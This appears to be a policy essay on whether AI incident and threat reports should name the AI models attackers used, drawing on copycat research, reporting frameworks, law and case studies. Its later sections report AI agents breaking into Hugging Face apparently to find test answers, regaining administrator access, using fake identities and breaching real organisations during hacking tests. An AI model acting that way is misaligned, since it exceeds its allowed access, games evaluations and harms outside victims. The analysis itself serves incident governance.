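Trend Micro's proposal doesn't support leaving out the names of AI systems. Flores and colleagues urge care with technical detail, but in the same article they name the exact Claude model they used to write the malicious code. They evidently saw the description of the malware as the risk. McArdle's question of whether readers really need a detail applies to names too, and FortiGate owners didn't need to know Claude's name. But a low-risk detail needs less justification than a high-risk one, and customers and researchers have uses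 for the name that FortiGate owners don't.

### Imitation after suicides and mass shootings

Researchers in other fields have studied whether publicity leads to similar acts. In *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, Boyd and Molyneux (2021) distinguish contagion, in which coverage incites people to act, from imitation, in which people learn from earlier offenders. The copycat argument about AI mostly concerns imitation, because most criminal hackers already have a motive.

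The evidence is strongest for suicide. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* summarises a meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared suicide rates before and after media reports. Suicides rose by 13% after extensive reporting, and when the reports gave the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily data from South Korea for 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides rose by 16.4% within a day of reports on celebrity suicides, and that people also imitated the methods.

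Before-and-after studies of suicide reporting can't fully separate the effect of the reports from the effect of the death itself. But the content of the reports seems to matter. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) cites research that associates more suicides with reports that describe a method, and fewer suicides with reports about people coping. Guidelines for journalists therefore advise against describing methods.

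Researchers disagree much more about mass shootings. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) fitted a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. They estimated that each mass killing with guns in the United States led to 0.30 more (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), and that the effect lasted 13 days on average. They estimated that each school shooting led to 0.22 more.

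They found no significant effect for shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these may be too common to be sensational. But their estimate was 0.28, nearly the same as for mass killings, though less certain. The data therefore give little support to the idea that the effect depends on sensational coverage.

Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek later found no clustering beyond chance. *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* found that the contagion model of Towers and colleagues fitted the same data better than Lankford and Tomek's model. Neither model measures media coverage, so even a clearly better fit wouldn't show that journalists caused the contagion.

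Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, measured news coverage. A simple correlation would be misleading because more shootings also lead to more coverage. To isolate the effect of coverage, they used deaths from extreme temperatures and wildfires around the world, which push shootings off the evening news but shouldn't otherwise affect the number of shootings. They estimated that average coverage on ABC's main news programme caused about three mass shootings in the following week, or 55% of all mass shootings in their sample.

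This is a surprisingly large effect. Jetter and Walker counted any shooting with at least four people shot, and their daily averages work out to just over one death per shooting, so most of these shootings were the smaller events for which Towers and colleagues found no significant effect. James Fox and colleagues, whose work Mohiyeddini also cites, found that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings.

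Campaigns such as No Notoriety ask the media not to name mass shooters. Their reasoning, as *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* explains, is that some shooters want fame and learn from the news that a shooting is almost certain to bring it. Some researchers follow the same rule, as in *Sociodemographic and psychological characteristics of school shooters in the United States*, a review that names no perpetrators. But the studies by Towers and colleagues and by Jetter and Walker don't separate the effect of a name from that of other coverage, so the effect of names alone remains uncertain. The rule may well be sensible anyway, since readers lose little without the names.

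The reasoning behind No Notoriety doesn't apply to naming AI systems. Leaving out a shooter's name removes a reward that a future shooter might want, but an attacker doesn't become famous because a report names Claude. The attacker's alias is a closer equivalent to the shooter's name, and threat reports publish aliases freely.

An AI system is more like the weapon. *A comparative content analysis of newspaper coverage* found that one in five articles about gun-removal laws described the specific firearms used in shootings, contrary to expert advice. The advice gives some support for caution, but it doesn't show that naming a gun leads others to choose it.

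The comparison with suicide reporting applies to methods. It would also apply to names if people could learn how to carry out an attack from the name alone. They can't with most AI systems, but they might with a service built to attack whatever target a customer types in.

Research on ordinary crime gives the copycat argument somewhat more support. According to Mohiyeddini, the criminologist Ray Surette concluded that copying is more common in property crime and other crimes committed for gain than in violence that expresses emotion. Most criminal hacking is for gain, so hackers may well copy each other more than shooters do. But Surette also found that offenders take instructions from the media more than they take motives, which is again a reason to withhold the method rather than the name.

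### Whether the provider can act first

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on who writes the report and what kind of model it names. A provider reporting on its own system chooses the publication date and can close the accounts and adjust its safeguards beforehand. Anthropic updated Claude's classifiers after studying banned accounts, and Google says it uses what it learns from misuse to strengthen its classifiers and its model. When someone else writes the report, the provider has this chance only if the author warns it before publishing, as researchers do when they find software flaws.

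A provider can fix a narrow problem fairly quickly, as Anthropic did with the technique Amazon found in Fable 5. A general weakness, such as a model's tendency to comply when given a false cover story, may take much longer to fix. If the provider can't fix it, an author can still name the system and leave out how the attacker exploited the weakness.

Naming an open-weight model can help other attackers, since its maker can't recall it. But withholding a famous name like Qwen would achieve almost nothing, because forum users recommend it to each other. For a little-known modified copy, an author could name the model family publicly and identify the exact file only to defenders who need to search for it.

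### Whether naming deters attackers

Publicity could also put attackers off. The forum users in ReliaQuest's report worry about bans, and some are willing to pay for accounts that are less likely to be banned. If they read that Anthropic caught an attacker, closed the accounts and shared what it knew with the authorities, they have a reason to avoid Claude. A report that mentions only "a commercial AI service" might make them slightly warier of every provider, but it gives them no particular reason to avoid Claude.

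No one has reliably measured whether naming AI systems in incident reports helps other attackers. Anthropic's data on banned accounts show no obvious sign that it does, but changes in detection make the data hard to interpret.

Attackers who avoid Claude may switch to another tool. ReliaQuest argues that safeguards are worthwhile even then, because they push attackers towards weaker and less reliable models. But that benefit is shrinking. Researchers told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that open-weight models are approaching the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Providers also have no record of what an attacker does on a local model, so deterring attackers from using Claude could leave investigators with less evidence without much reducing the number of attacks.

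Deterrence also depends on what the report reveals about the provider's monitoring. A report that a provider caught an attacker within an hour is a warning to others. Anthropic's account of the hacker who ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys is less discouraging, because it shows other criminals that stolen keys may keep working for weeks. They would learn much the same if Anthropic had not named Claude.

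## Naming to providers, to regulators and to the public

An author who worries about copycats or unfair blame can leave an AI system's name out of a public report and still give it to people who can act on it. The name is useful to four groups, and each needs different details with it.

| Reader | What they can do with the name | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Close accounts, look for related ones, repair safeguards | Account details, prompts, times of use, route of access |
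| Defenders | Search their own networks for traces | The harness, file fingerprints, internet addresses |
| Regulators | Notice a model that keeps turning up | Exact version, severity, counts that every company makes in the same way |
| The public | Judge companies, and judge the regulators too | How sure the author is, and what the AI did |

The provider needs the name first, as in software disclosure, because a stolen key works until somebody cancels it.

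Regulators learn little from a single case. Suppose ten security firms each investigate an attack that used the same coding assistant, and each publishes a report that mentions only "a commercial AI service". Each firm knows about its own case, but nobody knows that all ten involved the same assistant. If the firms also give a regulator the assistant's name, the regulator can see the pattern and question the provider. But if the regulator then does nothing, outsiders will find out only if the assistant is also named publicly.

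### Public, confidential and anonymised reports

In public reporting, everyone can read the name. In confidential reporting, the recipient learns the name but can't freely pass it on. In anonymised reporting, somebody removes identities before sharing the report. A regulator with confidential reports can therefore count the cases for each model, while a reader of anonymised reports usually can't. Replacing each name with a fixed code, such as "provider A", would let readers count cases by provider, but there are so few leading providers that many readers could guess who A was.

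"Anonymised" also doesn't specify which name was removed. It could be that of the person who reported the incident, the victim or the product, and only removing the product's name stops readers from comparing products.

An author can also split a report into a public summary and a confidential annex for regulators. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI companies' reports on how they use their own models. The annex would cover defences against malicious employees, who could use published details as a guide. An attack report could name the model in the summary and put the successful prompts in the annex.

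Naming a system confidentially can still hurt its provider. Amazon took its Fable 5 findings to officials instead of publishing them, and the model was offline for almost three weeks.

### What the reporting forms ask for

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out 29 questions for governments to use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares that framework with others and proposes its own template. Three other systems already collect incidents: the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database, and a sharing scheme run by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government.

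| Form or database | How it handles the AI system's name | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD common framework | System, version and company are all optional | Depends on who adopts it |
| OECD incident monitor | No category for the model or its maker | Everyone |
| AI Incident Database | Separate fields for the system, its developer and its deployer | Everyone |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Collects details of the AI system that was affected | Trusted members, after MITRE removes identities |
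| Template from Sidhu and colleagues | Model name and version are compulsory, with no field for the maker | The body that receives the report |

The OECD framework's seven compulsory questions cover the title, the description, the AI's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report could therefore meet the standard without identifying the AI system, although Perset and colleagues allow countries to make more questions compulsory.

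The framework is also poorly suited to attacks. A single field covers the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system. In the FortiGate case, Anthropic and DeepSeek developed the models and a criminal deployed them, so the field would list the companies alongside the attacker. One option for the AI's link to the incident is "overreliance and intentional misuse", which groups someone who trusted a chatbot too much with someone who used it to break into a bank. Another optional question covers the steps to reproduce the incident. For an attack, those steps would be the method, which is much riskier to publish than the AI system's name.

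The OECD's monitor gathers incidents from news articles. Its entry on the zero-day Google reported in May gives the industry, the harm and the AI's task, listed as "content generation". Google didn't name the model, but the entry has no category for that anyway. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* says the monitor will open to outside submissions, which would be a good time to add a category for the model.

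The AI Incident Database handles attacks better. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, updated in October, Atherton and McGregor (2026) list attackers among the possible deployers, so an editor can enter Anthropic as the developer, the criminal as the deployer and Claude as the system. They explain that an "implicated" system isn't necessarily to blame, and tell editors not to guess the developer from a system's style or popularity. Companies can reply through a form described in the AI Incident Database's *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, but only after publication.

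Under the guide, editors should avoid tags such as "Unknown" because they distort the database's counts. This is sensible, but it makes missing names harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether a name was unknown or withheld. Editors could record the difference in the optional note field.

A database can't supply names that its sources leave out. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2026 and found that editors reliably fill in its core fields, including the implicated system. But according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which analyses the same database, the developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents. A filled system field doesn't necessarily identify the product, because an editor can enter a general term such as "chatbot" or "deepfake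 technology".

MITRE's scheme removes identities so that organisations can share incidents without fearing for their reputation, MITRE's Christina Liaghati told IT Brew (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024). MITRE also made few fields compulsory so that more people would report. But the scheme is for incidents that affect an organisation's own AI systems, such as an attack on its chatbot. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists the useful information as the affected AI components, the affected system and users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. An attacker's own AI tool would fit only under "attacker".

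This difference in scope affects whom anonymity protects. Leaving out a company's name protects a victim when criminals attack the company's chatbot, but leaving out Anthropic's name when criminals use Claude to attack a firewall protects a supplier.

Colter and colleagues compare the scheme to CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and to ASIAS, a programme for sharing aviation safety data. The combination is odd because CVE publishes product names and ASIAS keeps airlines' data confidential, but MITRE uses both approaches. It also publishes case studies in ATLAS, its public knowledge base on attacks against AI systems, and these can name products. One describes how attackers exploited Ray, software for running AI workloads, for seven months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and a first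 "rapid response" report on an emerging incident.

Of the five templates, only the one from Sidhu and colleagues requires the model's name and version. Investigators can list several systems and mark which contributed most, so they could separate DeepSeek's work from Codex's in a case like Unit 42's. The template has no field for the maker, the harness or the route of access. Investigators could describe the harness and the route in the optional free-text fields, but a regulator would then struggle to count them.

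The template's bigger weakness is that it has no boxes for marking how certain the model's name is. Sidhu and colleagues want reporters to mark answers as known, estimated or unknown, and the template has boxes for this beside dates and numbers of people harmed. A reporter whose only evidence is a leftover settings file would have to enter "Claude" as if it were certain, or find another way to qualify it. Adding the same three boxes beside the name and version would fix this.

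Authors who don't want to rely on a form can also share a draft. The *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a voluntary partnership whose members share "pre-release publications", among other things. A company could use the partnership to circulate a report that names the AI system before deciding what to make public.

### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents to a government. These laws cover very few of the attacks in threat reports.

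The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed them in July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it may formally apply already. But according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the high-risk chapter, and Section 1 defines which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably applies to almost no one in December 2026. Even after the delay ends, a general coding assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

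The other duty, in Article 55, matters more for attacks. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies that haven't signed the code must still comply with the Act.

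Under the code, a provider's reporting deadline runs from when it learns that its model was involved. An outside investigator who privately names the model to its provider may therefore start the reporting period. A provider that neither detects an attack nor hears about it has nothing to report.

It is less clear when an attacker's misuse counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads "directly or indirectly" to certain harms, so the model probably doesn't need to have malfunctioned. But the harm must be death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Published accounts of the FortiGate break-ins report no deaths or disruption of that kind. A lawyer could argue that stealing personal data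 breaches fundamental rights, but a provider would probably dispute that.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and the office will receive serious incident reports about them. This should cover Claude Code running a Claude model. An independent harness running the same model would fall outside that rule, so related reports could go to different authorities.

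California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three are theft of model parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer. Ordinary misuse could count only under the fourth, harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For a cyberattack to count, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight.

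The law is aimed at disasters rather than more familiar crimes such as the FortiGate campaign, and none of the attacks described so far appears to meet its test. In most of them a human gave directions along the way, and no published account suggests losses large enough to qualify.

New York's RAISE Act imposes no duty until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the final version adopts California's definition instead. It will therefore miss the same attacks as California's law.

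| Law | Who must report | Does an attacker's misuse count? | Deadline | What is confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Probably, if the harm is severe enough | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other sensitive information |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Probably, if the harm is severe enough | 2 to 15 days under the code | The same |
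| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above the computing threshold | Only in a catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Reports are exempt from public records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, much as in California | Only in a catastrophe | 72 hours | Much as in California |

These duties fall on the company behind the AI. A security firm, cloud company or journalist who discovers which model an attacker used doesn't have to tell any of these authorities. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to name the model.

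The public will learn little from the reports themselves. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year. A reader might learn that there were two incidents, but not which companies had them.

Lowering the threshold would bring in more cases, perhaps too many. If Anthropic had to file a report for each of the 832 accounts in its study of banned users, a regulator would receive about 16 reports a week from one company. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining compulsory and voluntary reports. For AI-assisted attacks, a reasonable version would require a report on each attack that seriously harmed someone and a quarterly count of the rest, broken down by model.

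### Car crashes, near misses and guns

Other industries have debated the same choice for longer. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to find lessons for AI. They treat the type of incident, the recipient of the report and the reporter's anonymity as separate design choices. Three American systems show how much it matters which names a system publishes.

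In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash may have to be reported if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, but NHTSA extended this to five days in 2025. The agency publishes the reports with the company's name and the vehicle's make and model.

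Because NHTSA's reporting rule applies to every company, an honest company isn't at a disadvantage for disclosing information that its rivals would rather hide. NHTSA can also punish incomplete reports. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after its reports omitted that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

However, the published counts are easy to misread. In NHTSA's first release, in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, or about 70%. NHTSA warned that it hadn't adjusted the figures for the number of cars or the distance driven. Some makers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may hear about a crash only if a customer complains. A company can therefore look worse than its competitors because it monitors more closely, and the same applies to AI misuse.

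Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the written description of a crash. The public then knows who made the car but not which software version it was running or what went wrong. This is enough to embarrass the company, but the public often can't tell from it whether the company has fixed the problem.

**Near misses in aviation.** In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

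The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, was created to close that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report their mistakes and near misses. NASA's staff can call the person who filed a report with questions, and they remove identifying details before adding the case to a public database. The aviation regulator can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the regulator learns of it some other way. NASA has received more than two million reports.

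This system offers less support for keeping AI companies' names out of reports than it may seem to. NASA removes the names of people and airlines, which protects those who might otherwise stay silent, but its database normally keeps the type of aircraft. The equivalent for an AI attack would be to leave out the names of the employee who reported it and the company that was attacked, but to name the model. The comparison isn't exact, because the provider of a hosted model is like both the aircraft's maker and the airline.

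The system is also meant for events less serious than an accident. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report that names the airline and the aircraft. A break-in with victims is more like a crash, and an attempt that a provider blocked is more like a near miss. Aviation practice would suggest keeping reports of blocked attempts confidential and publicly naming the AI systems used in successful attacks.

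Outsiders can't check confidential reports, and because people choose whether to file them, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is.

When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can trace it from its maker to the shop that sold it and the first buyer. Since 2003, the Tiahrt Amendment has barred ATF from releasing trace records to most people outside law enforcement. ATF still publishes totals, such as the number of guns traced in each state. California plans a similar arrangement for AI incidents, in which the government keeps the names on file and publishes only anonymised totals.

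The restriction protects investigations that publicity could ruin. It also protects businesses from unfair conclusions, since a trace doesn't show that the dealer or the manufacturer did anything wrong, and a large dealer will have more traces than a small one. But it also hides important patterns in the data. ATF reported in 2000 that just over 1% of dealers had sold more than half of the guns it traced to active dealers, and the public can no longer get the records that would show which dealers those are.

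One shop's history suggests that this secrecy can help guns reach criminals. In 1999, a study of trace data identified a Milwaukee gun shop as the country's leading seller of guns that police later recovered. Within days, the shop stopped selling the small, cheap handguns that criminals favoured. In *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals*, Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006) found that the flow of new guns to the city's criminals then fell by 44%. In a later study, Webster and colleagues found that after Congress restricted trace data, the number of the shop's guns that reached criminals within a year of sale roughly tripled.

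This is one shop in one city, and other things changed over those years, so we can't tell from the figures how much of either change was due to publicity. The shop also had an obvious remedy, which an AI provider may not have. But law enforcement had access to trace data both before and after the restriction, and the main difference was that the public lost access. If that loss caused even part of the later rise, reporting only to the authorities was a poor substitute for making the data public.

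## Rules for naming, tested on hard cases

Authors of threat reports seem to decide case by case whether to name an AI system. Outsiders can't tell whether an author left a name out for a good reason, so it would help if authors followed a stated rule. There are at least four options:

1. **Never name.** The report describes every AI system by category only, such as "a commercial AI service".
2. **Always name.** The report names every AI system that the author believes the attacker used, as specifically as the author can.
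3. **Name for defenders.** The report names a system only if someone protecting a network can do something with the name that they couldn't do without it.
4. **Name by default.** The report names the system and its provider once the author has high confidence in the identification and has given the provider seven days' notice. If the author leaves a name out, the report gives the reason.

In an interview with Assured (2025), Trend Micro's Robert McArdle suggested a test for malware details, and the defender rule applies that test to names. The default rule's notice period comes from software disclosure, and its caution about guessing comes from the AI Incident Database's guide for editors.

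The table applies the rules to eight hard cases.

| Case | Never name | Always name | Name for defenders | Name by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several models | No names | All of them, including doubtful ones | Usually none | Those with strong evidence, each with its role |
| Open-weight model run locally | No name | The exact file | Named if it ran on victims' machines | The model family, with an obscure file identified only to defenders |
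| Reseller or stolen account | No name | The model requested, which may be wrong | Usually none | The service that received the requests, and the route |
| Model that refused most requests | No name | Named | Usually none | Named, with what it refused and what it did |
| Minor work, such as translation | No name | Named | None | Left out as minor, with a note |
| Safeguard gap still open | No name | Named at once | Usually none | Named without the method, or after a short delay |
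| Live police investigation | No name | Named at once | Usually none | Named unless the police object |
| Author sells a rival model | No name | Named | The author decides what helps | Named, with the provider's reply and the author's interests |

The defender rule gives nearly the same results as never naming. An author who follows it will almost never name Claude, Gemini or GPT, because defenders can rarely use the name of a hosted model.

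A rule against ever naming the AI system doesn't work when a company reports misuse of its own model. Anthropic, for example, can hardly describe misuse of Claude without revealing whose model it was. If only outside authors followed the rule, almost everything the public knew about misuse of a particular model would come from the company that sells it.

### Several models and local models

The rule of always naming models works badly when an attacker used several. Suppose an author is 90% sure of one model and 60% sure of each of two others. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that all three names are right is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 32%. Under the default rule, the author would name the first model and report that the attacker probably used two others that the evidence doesn't identify well enough to name. Even a correct list can mislead if it leaves out what each model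 did, as the BOSSAI operation showed.

The default rule is biased toward naming the products that leave the best logs. Claude Code, Codex and similar tools leave logs on the attacker's machine, so investigators will identify them with high confidence more often than tools that leave little behind. Mentioning unidentified models reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

The defender rule clearly favours naming only when a local model runs on the victim's machines, as UNC6508's did. If the model runs on the attacker's own hardware, its name gives defenders nothing to search for. The name may still interest regulators and researchers who want to know which open-weight models criminals find useful, and the default rule allows for that.

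### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold illicit access to AI services. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), its members collected customers' login details that had leaked online, used them to get into the services, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful content. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and two months later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

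It isn't obvious which company a report on this case should name. OpenAI made the image model, DALL·E, and Microsoft ran it as part of its Azure OpenAI Service. The login details belonged to Microsoft's customers, and the defendants allegedly acted as resellers. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) names OpenAI, DALL·E and the Azure service, and lists OpenAI among the defendants' victims. A report that the group "used OpenAI's model" would be accurate but would omit that OpenAI was also a victim.

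The complaint is less consistent about other AI companies. It names Google's cloud platform as a target of one defendant's software, but for two other defendants' software it refers only to "several other companies' generative AI services". A rule of always naming AI systems would require Microsoft to list those companies. But the design of a reseller's software shows only which services it could reach, not that anyone used them to make an image.

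The default rule works fairly well for stolen access. The author names the service that received the requests and explains that the attacker used stolen keys, but doesn't name the customers the keys were stolen from. The author sends the notice to the company that runs the service, which may not be the company that made the model.

Microsoft also left prompts and images out of its court filings, to avoid spreading harmful content, and did not name the celebrities. It identified the AI service but withheld material that could help imitators or hurt victims.

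### Refusals and minor work

Refusal rates can be misleading. If a model refuses 95 of an attacker's 100 requests but answers one of the other five with a working exploit, its safeguards failed on the request that mattered most. A fair report covers what the model helped with as well as how often it refused. If the report left out the model's name, the provider would get no credit for the refusals and face no questions about the exploit.

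The case for omitting an AI system's name is strongest when the attacker used it for translation, because a headline linking the chatbot to the attack would mislead readers more than inform them. Under the default rule, the author briefly notes that the attacker used a commercial chatbot for translation and that the report omits its name because the task was minor.

It can be hard to decide whether an AI's contribution to an attack was minor. For example, a victim may have believed a scam email because an AI translated it into fluent Korean. A reasonable test is whether the attack would probably have gone the same way without the AI.

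### Open safeguard gaps and police investigations

If an attacker bypassed a safeguard with a technique that still works, the author can usually name the system and withhold the technique. If the name alone would reveal most of the technique, it makes sense to delay naming the system briefly, with a fixed end date.

OpenAI handled a software flaw in much this way after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the exploited program only as third-party software because it was still working with the maker on a fix. A week later, it identified the program as Artifactory.

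Giving the reason for an omission can help attackers. If an author writes that a system's name is missing "because a safeguard gap remains open", attackers learn that one of the leading products has a gap. The wording "Withheld for security reasons until 1 March" reveals less.

A police investigation is a stronger reason to withhold a suspect's name than to withhold the name of an AI model. In its announcement, Microsoft named the AI service but not the two members of Storm-2139 it had identified in Illinois and Florida, because it wanted to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement and published an account of it within days.

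Naming the model could warn an attacker whose account the police are watching. But almost any public report on the attack would do the same, even without the name, so it would be better to delay the whole report. If the police object only to the name, the author can publish the report without it, note the objection, and add the name later.

### Authors who sell a rival model

Never naming and always naming are attractive mainly because neither lets authors favor their own products over a competitor's. The defender rule leaves the most room for such favoritism, because an author could sincerely conclude that naming a competitor's system helps defenders and naming its own doesn't. Under the default rule, an author could still be too quick to judge the evidence against a competitor as strong. A fixed confidence scale and the provider's right of reply limit that risk.

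Companies can also be reluctant to name a competitor. In late July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, found 19 cases in which models had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two cases involved its own GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from "another lab". The next day, ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reported that AISI had identified the other model tested as Anthropic's Mythos 5, and included statements from both companies.

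It was reasonable for OpenAI to write "another lab" instead of giving the name, since AISI had run the tests, held the evidence and was about to publish. If AISI had planned to withhold the name, OpenAI's wording would have put every other AI company under suspicion.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Nobody had told the models in AISI's test to attack outsiders. OpenAI's agents also had no such instruction when they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking.

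Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the first report published, described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said the model was "still not known". It could have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. This is a good way to report an unknown model, because readers could see that Hugging Face wasn't withholding a name.

Not knowing which models carried out an attack could still mislead readers. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, and readers could easily have taken the attack as an argument for one. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, and the public could not download either of them.

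The two companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, according to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

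OpenAI's first disclosure named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model". The technical report attributes most of the break-in to the pre-release model, an internal research prototype, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the only name readers recognised belonged to the model that did less. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without the safeguards that protect the commercial version. The headline "GPT-5.6 Sol hacked Hugging Face" would therefore be misleading, even though the model took part.

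OpenAI also made an exclusion statement, writing on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The technical report adds that on 19 July, an internal model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, had regained administrator access to Artifactory within the company's own systems. The two statements are consistent because this activity was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, but few readers of the 28 July statement would have guessed that it had happened.

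The names of other companies came out unevenly. The agents had launched much of the attack from software that a customer was running on a cloud platform. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI initially named the platform, but Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters identified it as Modal Labs on 28 July. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the customer had left the software open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own systems had not been breached. OpenAI's technical report names Modal and includes its defence, but it calls another company, whose service the agents used, only "Organization 1".

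A software label also pointed to the wrong people. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a correction that Hugging Face published on 30 July. An unknown third party had set up the exposed software and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a public hacking test, but the software had a feature that the real CyberGym lacks. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, the test its models were taking.

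### Irregular's tests

A second series of incidents involved Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test how well their models can hack. Irregular's test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but some were connected by mistake. Models looking for made-up targets broke into real organisations instead.

The AI companies differed in what they named. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, names Irregular and two of the three Claude models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but not the third, an internal research model. On 4 August, OpenAI named Irregular but not its own model. Meta also named Irregular, according to Willison (2026). OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular's *Addressing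 Recent Incidents* refers only to "some models".

*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular had declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. It had affected at least one, Google, which later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during an Irregular test, as Willison noted.

Irregular may not have known about the Gemini case in August, and it probably owes its clients confidentiality. But its silence left all its other clients under suspicion, including any that had done nothing wrong. It could have published how many clients were affected and how many it had checked, without naming any.

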